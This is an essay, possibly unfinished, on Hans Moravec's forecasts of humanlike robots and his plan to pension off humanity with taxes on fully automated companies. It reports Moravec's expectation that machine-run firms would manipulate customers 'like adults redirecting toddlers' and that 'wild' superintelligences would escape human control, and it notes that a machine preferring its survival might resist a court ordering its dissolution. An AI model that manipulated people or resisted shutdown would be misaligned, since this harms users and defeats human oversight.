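# Hans Moravec's plan for a retired humanity supported by robot industries

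## Who was Hans Moravec, and what did he expect robots to become?

Hans Moravec (born 1948) is a roboticist who predicted, in books and essays from 1988 to 1999, that machines would match human intelligence by about 2040 and go on to do all of humanity's work. He proposed that companies run entirely by machines pay taxes and that everyone live on the proceeds, which he described as the retirement of the human race. The machines would have human law built into their motives. People could turn themselves into superintelligences if they left Earth, and the rest of the universe would belong to them and to machines that had outgrown human control.

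Hans Moravec's forecast for robots, which underlies this plan, came out of his career building machines that see. He spent his first years in Kautzen, Austria, and grew up in Montreal. His curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, lists a first robot, built at age ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. He took degrees in mathematics and computer science in Canada, went to Stanford University in 1971, and received his doctorate in 1980 for a robot with a television camera. A large computer steered the robot by remote control through cluttered obstacle courses. Each course took about five hours. That year he joined the Robotics Institute of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, which makes industrial mobile robots that steer by vision.

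One of his thesis advisors at Stanford was John McCarthy, who founded its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. McCarthy worked on computer reasoning and held that existing computers needed only the right programs to be fully intelligent. Working on computer vision convinced Moravec otherwise, as he recalled in the preface to his second book, *Robot*, which he put online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998). Each image from the robot's camera had a million points. Just accessing every point took the laboratory's computer seconds, finding a few extended patterns took minutes, and matching the views from two eyes took hours. Human vision does far more every tenth of a second. Moravec concluded that humanlike performance needed about a million times more computing power.

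He turned this experience into a general claim about which mental skills are hard. He wrote in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that by 1965 computers could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. When researchers then attached cameras and arms to their computers, the best programs needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. He estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about as good at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense.

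His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do both superbly without our noticing. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and people are bad at it in absolute terms. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. For the trade publication IT World Canada, he put it in everyday terms, saying that vacuuming a rug is much harder for a computer than proving a theorem. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), a published exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, he accused McCarthy and other founders of the field of having tried to skim off "the conscious surface of human thought", when he thought most human cleverness lay below it.

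### Machines as offspring

In the 1991 essay, Moravec argued that human beings have two kinds of heredity. DNA carries the biological kind, and the cultural kind passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines. Culture already holds far more information than the genes do and changes much faster, but so far it has needed human bodies to keep it going. A fully intelligent robot would end that dependence, and Moravec wrote that we could then regard the machines as "the children of our minds".

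The phrase had been the title of his first book, *Mind Children*, which Harvard University Press published in October 1988. In it, Moravec described a coming world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he welcomed the prospect. Ten years later, in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his online synopsis of *Robot*, he conceded that robots could displace people from existence rather quickly. But he argued that since robots were our progeny "in more potent form", people ought to give them every advantage and bow out once they had nothing left to contribute.

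Machines may one day carry on human culture unaided, but it does not follow that people should welcome this. That depends on which parts of the culture the machines keep, since a machine could inherit all of our engineering without any of our decency. Moravec tended to assert rather than argue that machines would keep the parts that matter. In the 1991 essay he described intelligent machines as "sharing our goals", yet a few pages earlier he had predicted that robot slaves would slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own". His later interest in writing laws into the machines suggests that he did not think their likeness to humans would be enough.

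The idea still has adherents in the industry. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026), the science journalist Laura Spinney reports secondhand that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

### From the retina to the brain

To predict when such machines would arrive, Moravec needed to know how much computing a brain does. He measured this in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), where one instruction is a basic step such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory. He began with the retina because it is the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system and he had spent years writing programs that do a similar job.

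*Rise of the Robots*, Moravec's article in the December 1999 *Scientific American*, gives the fullest account of the calculation. The retina's circuitry checks about a million tiny regions of the image for edges and motion, each about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second. An efficient program needs at least 100 instructions per detection, so the retina does the work of a computer running a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain weighs about 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much as the retina's roughly 0.02 grams of processing tissue. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 gives 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million.

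Earlier in the decade he had estimated a tenth of that. The 1991 essay and its longer successor, *The Age of Robots* (1993), both gave ten trillion operations a second for the whole brain, or 10 million MIPS. All three texts used the same figure for the retina, but the multiplier rose from 10,000 to about 100,000. The tenfold difference is a fair indication of how coarse the method is, and Moravec himself called it coarse. It assumes that a gram of brain computes about as much as a gram of retina, regardless of its location or function.

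Moravec thought chess offered a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general computer, about one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), an online preview of the third chapter of *Robot*, argues that Kasparov could plausibly use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and that the match therefore supported the estimate. This support is weak, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency and one thirtieth is just the number needed to make the match fit the estimate.

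Moravec's forecast also relied on the growth of computing. In his essays of 1991 and 1993, he assumed a thousandfold improvement every twenty years, or a doubling every two. By 1998 he thought the pace had increased, from a doubling every two years up to the 1970s to every eighteen months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. He estimated that a typical personal computer of 1999 was about a million times too weak to perform like a brain, and he expected the gap to close in 30 or 40 years. That was more cautious than his own trend line, since a millionfold increase is twenty doublings, which would take twenty years at the 1990s rate. His estimate of 30 to 40 years corresponds to the slower rates of earlier decades.

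Moravec argued that robots had improved so little, despite steady progress in computers, because researchers had used the gains to buy cheaper machines. AI laboratories used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million computers by the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Computing per dollar rose about as fast as budgets fell, so an individual AI program ran at about 1 MIPS, the level of an insect, from 1960 to 1990. After that, prices could hardly fall further and power began to climb, reaching 10 MIPS in 1993 and over 100 in 1997. Moravec credited this increase for programs that read text, recognised speech and drove cars across the country.

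In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec stated as a general rule that AI improves at the pace at which its researchers get faster hardware. Hanson challenged this by asking whether Moravec would endorse giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest, since that would greatly speed up progress if it depends on the typical researcher's computer.

Enough computing power would also not produce a mind by itself, since somebody must still write the programs. Moravec took the philosophical position that behaviour arises from physical law, which computers can simulate. He also said how he could be proved wrong. If he was mistaken, he wrote in 1999, people would find particular animal or human skills that robots could not master even with computing power to match the whole brain. He knew of no evidence that his account was missing a principle of this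 kind.

His target dates moved over the years, and he was candid about it. In a 1978 magazine article, he suggested that a crash programme linking millions of microprocessors might produce humanlike performance in as little as ten years. In *Mind Children*, he expected it in $10,000 computers in forty years, by 2028. Ten years later, in *Robot*, he again expected it in forty years, but in $1,000 computers, so the two forecasts are not quite for the same thing. *Mind Children* also gave a slightly later date for robots in everyday use. Kirkus Reviews (1988) opened its review with Moravec's belief that robots with human intelligence would be "common within fifty years".

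### Four generations of robots

Moravec based his timetable on computing power and its stages on animals. He expected engineers to retrace the evolution of the brain, starting with the simplest brains. He called the product a universal robot, a machine that would be to physical work what a general-purpose computer is to information. The table lists the dates from the 1993 essay, along with his original figures for processing power and his 1999 revisions.

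| Generation | Dates | MIPS (1993) | MIPS (1999) | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Lizard | Finding its way and handling objects in ordinary surroundings |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Mouse | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 million | 5 million | Monkey | Simulating the world and rehearsing in it |
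| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3 million | 100 million | Human | Reasoning |

The human-level figure rose more than thirtyfold between the two versions. The 1993 figure of 3 million MIPS may be a slip, because it seems inconsistent with the rest of the essay. It is less than a third of the 10 million MIPS that Moravec gave there for a whole brain, and it makes the last step in the series a threefold increase, when each earlier step is about thirtyfold. A figure of 30 million would have fitted the series.

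Moravec expected first-generation robots to run fixed programs, with the brain power of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine". In the 1991 essay, he followed one kitchen accident through the generations. A first-generation robot that bangs its elbow while chopping beef for a Stroganoff will keep banging it, and the owner has to find the robot another place to work or beg the manufacturer for a fix.

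A second-generation robot has alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and each alternative has a number for how desirable it is. Separate small programs, which Moravec later named conditioning modules, adjust these numbers. Some detect trouble, such as collisions, and lower the numbers for whatever the robot has just done. Others detect good conditions, such as a charged battery or a job finished efficiently, and raise them. If chopping with one hand causes enough collisions, the robot switches to the other. The choice of modules therefore determines what a robot learns to do or avoid, and Moravec later proposed governing whole companies the same way.

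Third-generation robots have a simulator, a software model of their surroundings. Before cooking, a robot runs through the recipe many times in a simulated kitchen. Each simulated bump adjusts the numbers just as a real one would, so the robot gets the real meal right. If the model includes people, the robot can also learn a skill by watching somebody and can explain itself. Moravec, who called this a kind of consciousness, imagined asking a robot why there were candles on the table and hearing that its owner liked candlelit dinners and that it liked to please its owner.

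The last step joins a reasoning program to the simulator. If told that water is running in the bathtub, the robot adds the flow to its model of the house, finds that the simulated tub overflows, and goes to turn off the tap, even though nobody has given it a rule about bathtubs. Such a robot could accept goals as general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot" and work out the details. In 1999 Moravec was sure that these machines would outperform people in every area, and he expected entire corporations without human employees or investors.

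In the 1993 essay, Moravec explained why each generation should lead to the next. At each stage, supercomputers at the factory, supervised by humans, would do work that the robots could not yet do themselves. The supercomputers would learn skills for the first generation, test conditioning programs in simulation for the second, and reason out complicated control programs for the third. A decade later, robots would carry that much computing power on board and do the work themselves.

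The even spacing of the decades comes entirely from the hardware curve. Evolution took some 300 million years to complete the first stage, from insect-like complexity to something lizardlike, and only about 50 million to complete the last. Moravec suspected his schedule was "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". It was already proving too bold in the short run. He admitted in 1998 that the household robots he had hoped for in *Mind Children* did not exist; the small companies that made their forerunners had failed to find customers. By 1999 he expected the first universal robots "perhaps by 2010", at the end of the decade he had originally given them. He kept 2040 as the date for human-level machines.

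### How retirement entered the plan

Moravec seems to have thought about replacing people before he thought about supporting them. In the passages of *Mind Children* that readers have excerpted, he wrote that human DNA would be "out of a job" and that culture would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. None of these passages mentions an income, a pension or any other provision for the remaining people. Moravec did describe in the book how individuals could join the machines, by replacing every part of the body and brain with an artificial substitute while preserving the person.

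*Mind Children* (1988) probably said little or nothing about how humanity would be provided for. Tom Easton, the book columnist of the magazine *Analog*, gives some indirect support for this in *Moravec's Mind Age* (1997), an email that contains his review of the sequel in manuscript. His summary of *Mind Children* covers the development of robots, the transfer of minds into computers and the replacement of biological intelligence. He mentions economics only when he turns to the sequel, where he found "considerable space" devoted to it.

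Near the end of *The Universal Robot*, in July 1991, Moravec briefly imagined industry moving out to the resources of the solar system and leaving Earth as "a nature preserve subsidized from space". He did not explain who would pay the subsidy, or why machines that no longer needed people would keep paying it. He then described an operation that would turn people into machines, for those who found life on the preserve pointless. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of the patient's brain, writes a program that imitates it, checks the imitation against the original while the patient watches, and then removes the layer. It repeats this with each layer below until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer.

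Two years later, Moravec expanded the subsidy into a broader plan in *The Age of Robots*. The essay described taxes on automated companies, a pension for everyone, laws built into the machines' motives, and the terms on which people could leave to become what he called Exes. It was published in April 1994 in the proceedings of the first Extropy Institute conference, a meeting on transhumanist thought.

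In his *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, the writer Dike Blair described Moravec's manuscript *The Age of Mind*, which covered the four generations of robots and "the eventual retirement of humanity", and said Bantam Books would publish it in early 1994. Easton, who received the manuscript under the title *Mind Age*, reported that Bantam had cancelled the project. Oxford University Press finally published the book as *Robot* in November 1998, though citations usually date it to 1999. Its sixth chapter kept the title *The Age of Mind*, and the reviewer for The Globe and Mail wrote of that chapter that "the Moravec who wrote Mind Children is back in town".

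As the reviewer had noticed, the book is divided between chapter 5, which contains the arrangements for people, and the later chapters, which follow the machines into space. In his synopsis, Moravec compared the arrangements to the care that some grown children give their elderly parents. With advance planning and diligent maintenance, people could create "tame" superintelligences and induce them to protect and support humanity "for a while". He assigned the future itself to the "wild" ones, so he expected humanity's retirement to end even in his most fully worked-out version of it.

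Moravec made reasoning the last ability his robots would gain because he thought a reasoning program needed orderly facts about the real world, which only a robot's simulator could supply. The programs of his day worked on small amounts of clean information prepared by people, so a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. He expected ordinary computer programs to get facts about the real world from robots later.

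By 2026, events had run in nearly the opposite order. Programs that had never had a body, trained largely on human-written text, could reason in ordinary language, mathematics and code. Moravec had hoped that by 2010 a robot could take over the chores of an unfamiliar house, but most households still could not buy one.

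## How would people live once robots did all the work?

To explain who would pay for humanity's nature preserve, Moravec started with the industrial revolution, when machines had also taken over people's work. *The Age of Robots* describes how it destroyed cottage industries, enriched factory owners and left millions of home workers competing for a few jobs tending machines. Eventually the working day halved, so factories needed more people and wages rose. Moravec told Blair that the unions had solved the problem by spreading the work and its gains over more workers.

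Moravec thought that shortening working hours had "run out of steam" as a remedy. Each round of automation displaces one group of workers and creates different jobs for a smaller group. Pay falls if many people have the skills to compete for the new jobs, while if few do, those few earn well and work long hours. Either way, some people overwork while others have no job. Shorter hours can spread the work more evenly only while a fair amount of it remains. Once cheap robots could do nearly everything, the average working day would have to shrink almost to zero to keep everyone usefully employed.

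Retraining has the same limit. In *The Robot Revolution*, a TIME cover story (Friedrich, 1980), the industrial consultant Harley Shaiken predicted that retraining would eventually become impossible because there would be no jobs to retrain for. Friedrich thought this was probably an exaggeration, but Moravec's forecast implied that it was literally true.

Moravec expected that almost everyone might end up working to amuse other people while robots ran farming and manufacturing. He thought much of the work done in 1993, including government bureaucracy, cosmetic medicine and speculative writing, already served questionable needs. But people would still have to buy food from the robot industries. A barber can buy bread today because bakery workers pay for haircuts. If robots ran the bakery, the barber would spend money there and earn none back, because robots don't need haircuts. Money would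 pile up in the automated industries and prices would collapse. In what Moravec called "the ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could buy.

Moravec then corrected this picture, because companies have owners as well as workers. A company can replace a worker with something more efficient, but a shareholder keeps collecting dividends until he sells his shares. The owners would therefore keep buying services, and everyone else would live by supplying them. He compared this to feudal society, with robots as the serfs and capital in place of land. Feudal townspeople, who ranked between the serfs and the lords, made a living by trading with each other, and the most prosperous sold to the gentry.

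Moravec predicted that people would not let hereditary capitalists lord it over them. The majority would have more free time, better communications and more democracy than people had in 1993, and "would vote to change the system". He wrote that social democracies already raised the incomes of the poorest as far as their economies could bear, and that robots would make that minimum very high. Much of the plan depends on this political prediction, because everyone except the owners would need a vote to secure their income, and votes must still decide things when machines run the economy.

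### The retirement age falls to birth

Moravec wanted to provide the new income by expanding the American Social Security system. The system paid current retirees with money from current workers, although the government had presented it as a fund in which workers saved for their own retirement. He expected there would soon be too few workers to support the large generation born after the Second World War, so the government would have to top up pensions from general taxes. Taxes on companies could then help fund pensions too. He told Blair that the system could lower the retirement age one age bracket at a time, as automation shut workers out of the job market, until people were retired from birth.

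In *Superhumanism*, his 1995 profile of Moravec for *Wired*, Platt asked how an economy could flourish with penniless consumers. Moravec gave the same answer more briefly. Companies would pay a tax, and everyone would receive it as lifetime social security. Elon University's database of old predictions labels the passage a paraphrase, which is right for the line about retirement beginning at birth. Moravec had already made the same point to Blair in his own words.

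Moravec admitted that the payments could go by other names, but he thought the word "pension" was meaningful. The name also matters in practice because people generally regard a pension as something the recipient has earned. Friedrich had observed in 1980 that if robots did more of the work, more people would live on some kind of subsidy, which might take a prestigious form, such as long-term free education, or the disdained form of welfare.

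In Moravec's plan, general taxes first help fund pensions because there are too few workers, and the retirement age later falls because there are too many. Governments usually respond to a shortage of workers by keeping people at work longer. The United States had already done so when Moravec wrote, since Congress voted in 1983 to raise the age for a full pension from 65 to 67 in steps. This policy would therefore have to reverse before the retirement age could fall gradually towards birth, and Moravec did not say what would cause the reversal.

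"Despite my free-market reflexes", Moravec told Blair, he thought redistribution was the only answer. High rewards make sense when they get people to work harder and better, but he saw no point in them once even people at their best could not match the machines.

### Would the money really stop flowing?

Moravec's story about the warehouses suggests that an automated economy would stop working without a pension. An invented example can test this. In a community of a hundred people, five own all the robot companies. The companies pay no wages, have no other costs, and sell goods worth 1,000 a year. The government takes 600 in tax and gives everyone an equal share of 6. The owners split the remaining 400 as dividends, or 80 each. The other ninety-five people can now spend 570 in total and the owners 430, so the companies can take in 1,000 again.

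The table compares this with four other arrangements. The figures show how much each person buys from the robot companies in a year.

| Arrangement | Each of the 5 owners | Each of the other 95 | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 600, shared equally | 86 | 6 | 1,000 |
| No tax, owners buy only robot goods | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |
| No tax, owners also pay the others 300 for services | 140 | about 3 | 1,000 |
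| No tax, owners leave 400 unspent | 120 | 0 | 600 |
| No tax, all 100 people hold equal shares | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

Without the tax, sales still come to 1,000 as long as the owners spend their dividends, whether on robot goods or on hiring the others as cooks and musicians, who then buy robot goods themselves. Sales fall only if the owners hoard, and even then the falling prices that Moravec predicted could compensate. If prices dropped by two fifths, 600 would buy what 1,000 had bought before.

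The owners could also invest their 400 in new factories, which counts as spending because they would buy the machinery from other companies. Moravec was right that robots would not buy frivolous things, but robot companies would still buy energy, materials and research from each other. Such an economy could keep growing with very few human customers.

The second row of the table is more worrying than the warehouses because business there is excellent even though ninety-five people buy nothing. A pension would still be a good way to divide what the robots make, but the economy can run without one. This weakens Moravec's position politically. Owners would have a selfish reason to support the tax if their companies could not survive without customers who receive a pension. Because the companies can survive without them, the tax's supporters would have to win on votes alone.

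Economists who have since studied machines that replace workers also stress how income is distributed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) called inequality one of the main challenges of such technology. They attributed it to the surplus that goes to innovators and to changes in what labour and other inputs can earn. Moravec's forecast is an extreme case of the second cause, in which human labour earns almost nothing. *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning* reports that most economists expect automation to raise income overall, then discusses who would get the gains.

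Moravec was relaxed about how output would be divided because he expected there to be so much of it. If output in the example grows a hundredfold, to 100,000, and the tax drops from 60 per cent to 6, everyone receives 60, ten times as much as before. But each owner now has 18,860, which is more than three hundred times as much as anyone else, up from about fourteen times. Whether voters would be content depends on whether they compare themselves with their grandparents or with the owners. Moravec's argument depends on voters caring enough about the owners' wealth to vote for the tax, but not so much that they keep raising it until companies leave.

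A corporate tax might also raise less than the example suggests, because the example treats all sales as profit. Moravec thought that common manufactured goods would become too cheap and plentiful to be very profitable, as basic food already was in rich countries. Companies would have to keep inventing unique products just to pay their taxes, and the pension would depend on the profits from those products. Even a small pension would buy a lot if necessities cost almost nothing. But land, energy and raw materials might still be scarce, and their owners could charge for them. A tax on those resources might raise more than a tax on companies that lose their profits to competition.

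### Shares instead of a pension

Just before describing his pension plan, Moravec mentioned an earlier proposal by James Albus, who headed the automation division of the National Bureau of Standards, the American government's measurement laboratory. In the early 1980s, Albus had suggested that every citizen should own stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Most people would live on their stock income, and those who squandered their stock could work for others.

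Other AI researchers were worrying about incomes at the time. Nils Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil and that people ought to welcome this, since most would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. He found it paradoxical that people feared it instead, and gave an economic and a psychological reason for their fear. He ended with the problems of moving to the kind of economy that AI would make possible. Albus's trusts and Moravec's pension are both attempts to make that transition.

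Albus's plan corresponds to the last row of the table, in which everyone receives 10. A tax that took all the profits and shared them out would also pay everyone 10, so the two plans can produce identical incomes, but they differ in how secure those incomes are. Both rest on law. A pension depends on a tax rate, which a new government can change in its first budget, and a government can also let a pension shrink by neglecting it. A share is property, so a government that wants it back must confiscate it, which courts and voters tend to resist more strongly.

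Shares can also give people some say in what companies do. In *Citizen Capitalism*, the law professor Tamara Belinfanti proposes a national fund, built up from donations by corporations and wealthy individuals, that would give every participating adult one share with a supplementary income and shareholder voting rights. Moravec's pensioners would influence companies only as voters and customers. *Who owns the robots rules the world* applies the case for ownership to people who still have jobs. It argues that workers will become serfs, the role Moravec's comparison gave to robots, unless they own part of the capital that replaces them.

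A plan based on shares has to stop people from selling them. If robots do all the useful work, someone who has sold his birthright can live only by amusing those who kept theirs, and over a few generations most of the stock could end up with a few families again. Later designs deal with this. The People's Policy Project (2018), an American think tank, proposed a fund in which every American would own shares that they could not sell. The government would gradually buy stocks, bonds and real estate for the fund, which would pay everyone a yearly dividend from its investment income. One of its models was the Alaska Permanent Fund, created in 1976. Albus also changed his plan. According to *Path to a Better World* (2013), a review of his 2011 book of that name, he eventually proposed that the government grant individuals credit and require them to invest it in capital assets.

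Moravec gave no reason for preferring pensions to trusts. He may have thought that pensions had already done much to spread ownership, since he claimed that the public indirectly owned most of the country's capital through private pension funds. He offered no figures for this. Even if he was right, people who had never had a job would own none of that capital, because private pensions are funded from wages. Social Security did have a practical advantage, since it already existed and could grow in small steps, whereas a trust has to acquire the companies before it can pay anyone.

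Another advantage of taxes is that they are compulsory, whereas a company can choose not to pay a dividend. This matters more if shareholders are weak. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), an article on Moravec's second book, reported that he expected people to own robot corporations "only nominally", with superhuman minds in charge. Nominal owners might have a certificate and a vote but no way to get the money. However, a company that could ignore its shareholders might also ignore the tax office, which is why Moravec wanted the duty to pay taxes written into the companies' motives.

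The argument for broad ownership continues in the current debate about AI. In *Who Owns the Automated Future?*, the newsletter writer daveshap proposes that every household have voting shares and stakes in robotics companies, data centres, chip manufacturers, the power grid and other core assets. He would spread ownership through a national wealth fund and state funds, without letting the state concentrate it. His proposal is similar to Albus's but covers more assets and puts more emphasis on votes.

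### Companies that can move away

Moravec expected poor countries to benefit from automation. He told Blair that a lack of skills kept them out of the world economy, and that skills would matter less as industries needed fewer people. Some places already competed for industries that employed hardly anyone, just for the tax revenue, and a small town might support itself by hosting a prison. Poor countries could likewise attract industries by offering sites and raw materials at low tax rates. Part of the income could provide people with hand-held teaching machines and eventually robot tutors, which would educate them for life in the world community, since they would not need jobs.

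Moravec cited Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, which have a great deal of oil, as countries that had already managed something like this. A poor country without minerals has mostly had cheap labour to offer, and robots would make that worthless. It could offer plenty of sites for robot industries, but so could every other country. Albus had told Friedrich that a country that used the same technology to run its factories around the clock with only a few workers "could easily dominate the world economically".

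Moravec expected companies to operate globally while small communities, which he called tribes, taxed them and paid out the money as pensions. Any tribe that taxed too heavily would drive its companies away and lose its income. He thought such tribes would "learn modesty of expectation", as earlier tribes had after overburdening their land.

The comparison fails because companies, unlike berry patches, can move to a neighbour who takes less. Suppose ten tribes each host a company with a profit of 100 and tax it at 60 per cent. One tribe cuts its rate to 50 per cent, and all ten companies move there. Its revenue rises from 60 to 500, and the others collect nothing until they undercut it. The tribes can keep undercutting each other until the rate is close to zero, even if none of them is greedy. The pressure to cut taxes would be stronger in Moravec's world than it is now, because a company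 with no employees does not need a trained workforce, a pleasant climate or good schools. Moravec predicted that the companies would gradually move to cheap places that people avoid because they are too hot, cold, poisonous or remote.

Moravec partly anticipated this. He said in the interview that there had to be "a little bit of human collusion", and suggested that a body like the United Nations or the World Bank could require any robot company that settled in a country to pay taxes to that country's people. He meant this mainly to protect countries that could not protect themselves. The example suggests that rich countries would need it too, and any member could gain by breaking the agreement.

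A tribe could also tax the profit a company makes on sales to the tribe's members, wherever the company keeps its factories. The company could escape the tax only by giving up those customers, and it would have little reason to do so as long as it kept some of the profit. Shareholders also keep receiving dividends after a company moves abroad, whereas people who live on local taxes lose the income it provided.

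### Life without a job

An income deals with only one of the two fears Nilsson identified. The other is psychological, and Moravec answered it by pointing to people who already lived comfortably without much work. He rejected existing retirement communities as a model, because most of their residents had finished their life's work and were losing their health. He preferred the oil states of the Persian Gulf, where he thought foreign labour bought with oil money filled the role of robots. In a single generation, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had spread their new wealth widely among their citizens through free health care, free education and undemanding government jobs. Less than three years after Iraq invaded Kuwait, he wrote that most citizens seemed happy simply to live their lives and that only poorer neighbours endangered their stability.

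The Gulf states fit Moravec's plan less well than he supposed. He told Blair that almost everybody there was rich, but this is true only if one leaves out the foreign workers, and foreigners outnumber citizens in Kuwait and the Emirates. Machines could replace those workers, but a robot economy could still exclude whole countries, just as the Gulf states shared their wealth among citizens and excluded the people who did the work. The Gulf states' money also came from buyers who earned their living elsewhere, and a fully automated world would have no such buyers. Most importantly, the governments owned the oil and hereditary rulers decided how to share it. Moravec's best example of widely shared wealth therefore involved neither a tax on private companies nor voters who had overthrown a hereditary elite, and is closer to a state version of Albus's trusts.

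Moravec also admired Switzerland, where he thought generous welfare and Italian immigrant labour had spared citizens the desperation that drives people into unpleasant jobs. The country still produced world-class people in every field, though with slightly less flamboyance than average. Switzerland may show that people can be secure and still ambitious, but Moravec conceded that most Swiss citizens worked, so it is little evidence about people who have nothing useful to do.

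Moravec's oldest model for this life was the hunter-gatherer. In a good climate, he wrote, an afternoon of picking berries or catching fish feeds a family for several days, and people can spend the rest of their time with their children, socialising or resting. In his 1991 essay, he had traced our instincts about work to this way of life. Farming supported more people but required more work, which did not suit those instincts. People had been trying to escape that work ever since by taming animals, keeping slaves and building machines, and robots would complete the escape. Yet if our instincts come from foraging, they prepared us for a few hours of work that mattered, such as fishing to feed a family, whereas a pensioner would fish only as a hobby.

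Moravec's remaining example was rich families, which often produce generations of content, "even smug", heirs. These heirs suggest that people can be happy on money they have not earned. But they live among people who work, can take jobs themselves if they get bored, and enjoy a status that would disappear if everyone were an heir.

People worried about status in 1980 too. Friedrich noted that people have traditionally judged themselves and their neighbours by their wages, but that they don't have to, since millionaires, soldiers, vagabonds and poets have always judged themselves by other things. He expected handmade things, even a pair of knitted socks, to become prized for their rarity. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov told him that robots would leave people the intrinsically human tasks, such as sports, entertainment and scientific research. In Moravec's forecast, however, companies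 would use machines to do the research as well. People could still do science, but only as they now play chess, knowing that a computer is better at it.

Moravec expected big cities to lose their economic advantages and people to scatter to places with more room, linked by good communications and served by personal robots. Albus had also expected people to escape what he called "the pressures of urbanization". Moravec thought large countries would matter less too, once taxes on local industries could support a small community. People would keep few possessions, because machines would build whatever they needed on the spot by laying down materials in thin layers, and take it apart afterwards. He thought people would no more stockpile goods than hoard fruit in an orchard.

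People would return to what Moravec called a comfortable tribalism. Some tribes would share a place and others only an interest. He had watched groups of the second kind form on Usenet, a network of discussion boards with about ten million subscribers in 1993. Regular users praised, recruited, condemned and ostracised each other, and when a group grew too noisy, parts of it split off. He expected later tribes to meet in shared virtual worlds. Some would imitate an earlier period, as the Amish do, and others would pursue wisdom, pleasure, ugliness or banality further than anyone had before. He also hoped for less violence, because he suspected that crowded city life set off old reflexes against overpopulation and that people living in luxury would be harder to rouse against minorities. This was speculation, and his own account of the Gulf states included criminals as well as achievers.

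Retired people's only remaining economic role would be as customers. Robot services would be cheap but not free, and companies would compete for people's limited incomes by offering robotic playmates, personalised works of art, cures for every ailment and holidays anywhere in the solar system. Any company that failed to interest people would go out of business, so Moravec expected companies to build increasingly accurate models of human psychology and manipulate people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He considered this part of the machines' job rather than a malfunction.

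## What would make robot corporations obey human law?

A company that could steer its customers like toddlers would have little reason to fear tax enforcement, so Moravec had to explain why it would keep paying for their retirement. He gave his answer in *The Age of Robots*, and repeated it almost word for word in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (Moravec, 1995) after stressing that the paradise would keep running only if the automated companies kept cooperating.

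Moravec's second book, *Robot*, gives a reason why robot corporations might stop obeying human law. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes the relevant passage at length. South America's mammals were mostly marsupials until an isthmus joined the continent to North America. Within a few thousand years, northern mammals with slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems had wiped out almost all the marsupials. Moravec expected robots to do the same to people in a completely free market, even without ill will. Robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until people could no longer afford to live.

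The danger in the essays was warehouses full of unsold goods, but in the book the industries want the resources for themselves, so customers alone cannot restrain them. Moravec saw "some breathing room" because governments already make companies do things that the market would not, mainly by taxing them. He thought this coercion could support people in high style, perhaps for a long while. Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, called the passage "a textbook dystopia". He reported that Moravec went on to say humanity's main job in the 21st century would be to secure the industries' cooperation through laws requiring them to be "nice".

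### Courts, customers and voters

Moravec expected the first fully automated companies to evolve from existing firms and keep their legal status, and he did not propose a new one for robots. A company can own property and make contracts, as a person can, but it has no right to life. Competitors can drive it out of business, creditors can bankrupt it, and courts can fine it, restrict its operations or dissolve it. Moravec thought courts could still punish a company in these ways when it had no people to fine, imprison or execute.

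Moravec also expected that by the middle of the 21st century a robot company's biggest expense would be tax and that most of its income would come from "choosy human customers". The tax gives these customers their power, because it moves money from the companies to people every year, and the companies as a group can get it back only by selling people something they want. Without the tax, robot companies could survive by selling to each other.

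People would set the tax rates, because only people would vote. Moravec saw no precedent or motive for giving robots the vote, and he counted voting among the very few advantages humans would keep. The City of London is a partial precedent, because companies there appoint voters for local elections, although those voters are people. Shareholders hardly figure among his controls, which is consistent with The Futurist's report that he expected human ownership to be nominal.

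Voters' main job would be to protect their retirement benefits. Moravec admitted that the robots would be "a moving target", since they would keep improving, but he expected the means of controlling them to improve as well. If a company misbehaved, people could pay other companies to punish it by force. They could also intervene in its software before it did anything wrong.

The controls inside the software matter more, because the outside ones partly depend on them. A fine deters a company today because its managers or owners dislike losing money. In a company without people, the software has to weigh the loss as heavily as they would. The threat of dissolution likewise works only if the machine prefers to survive, and one that prefers it too strongly might resist the court.

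### Law as a motive

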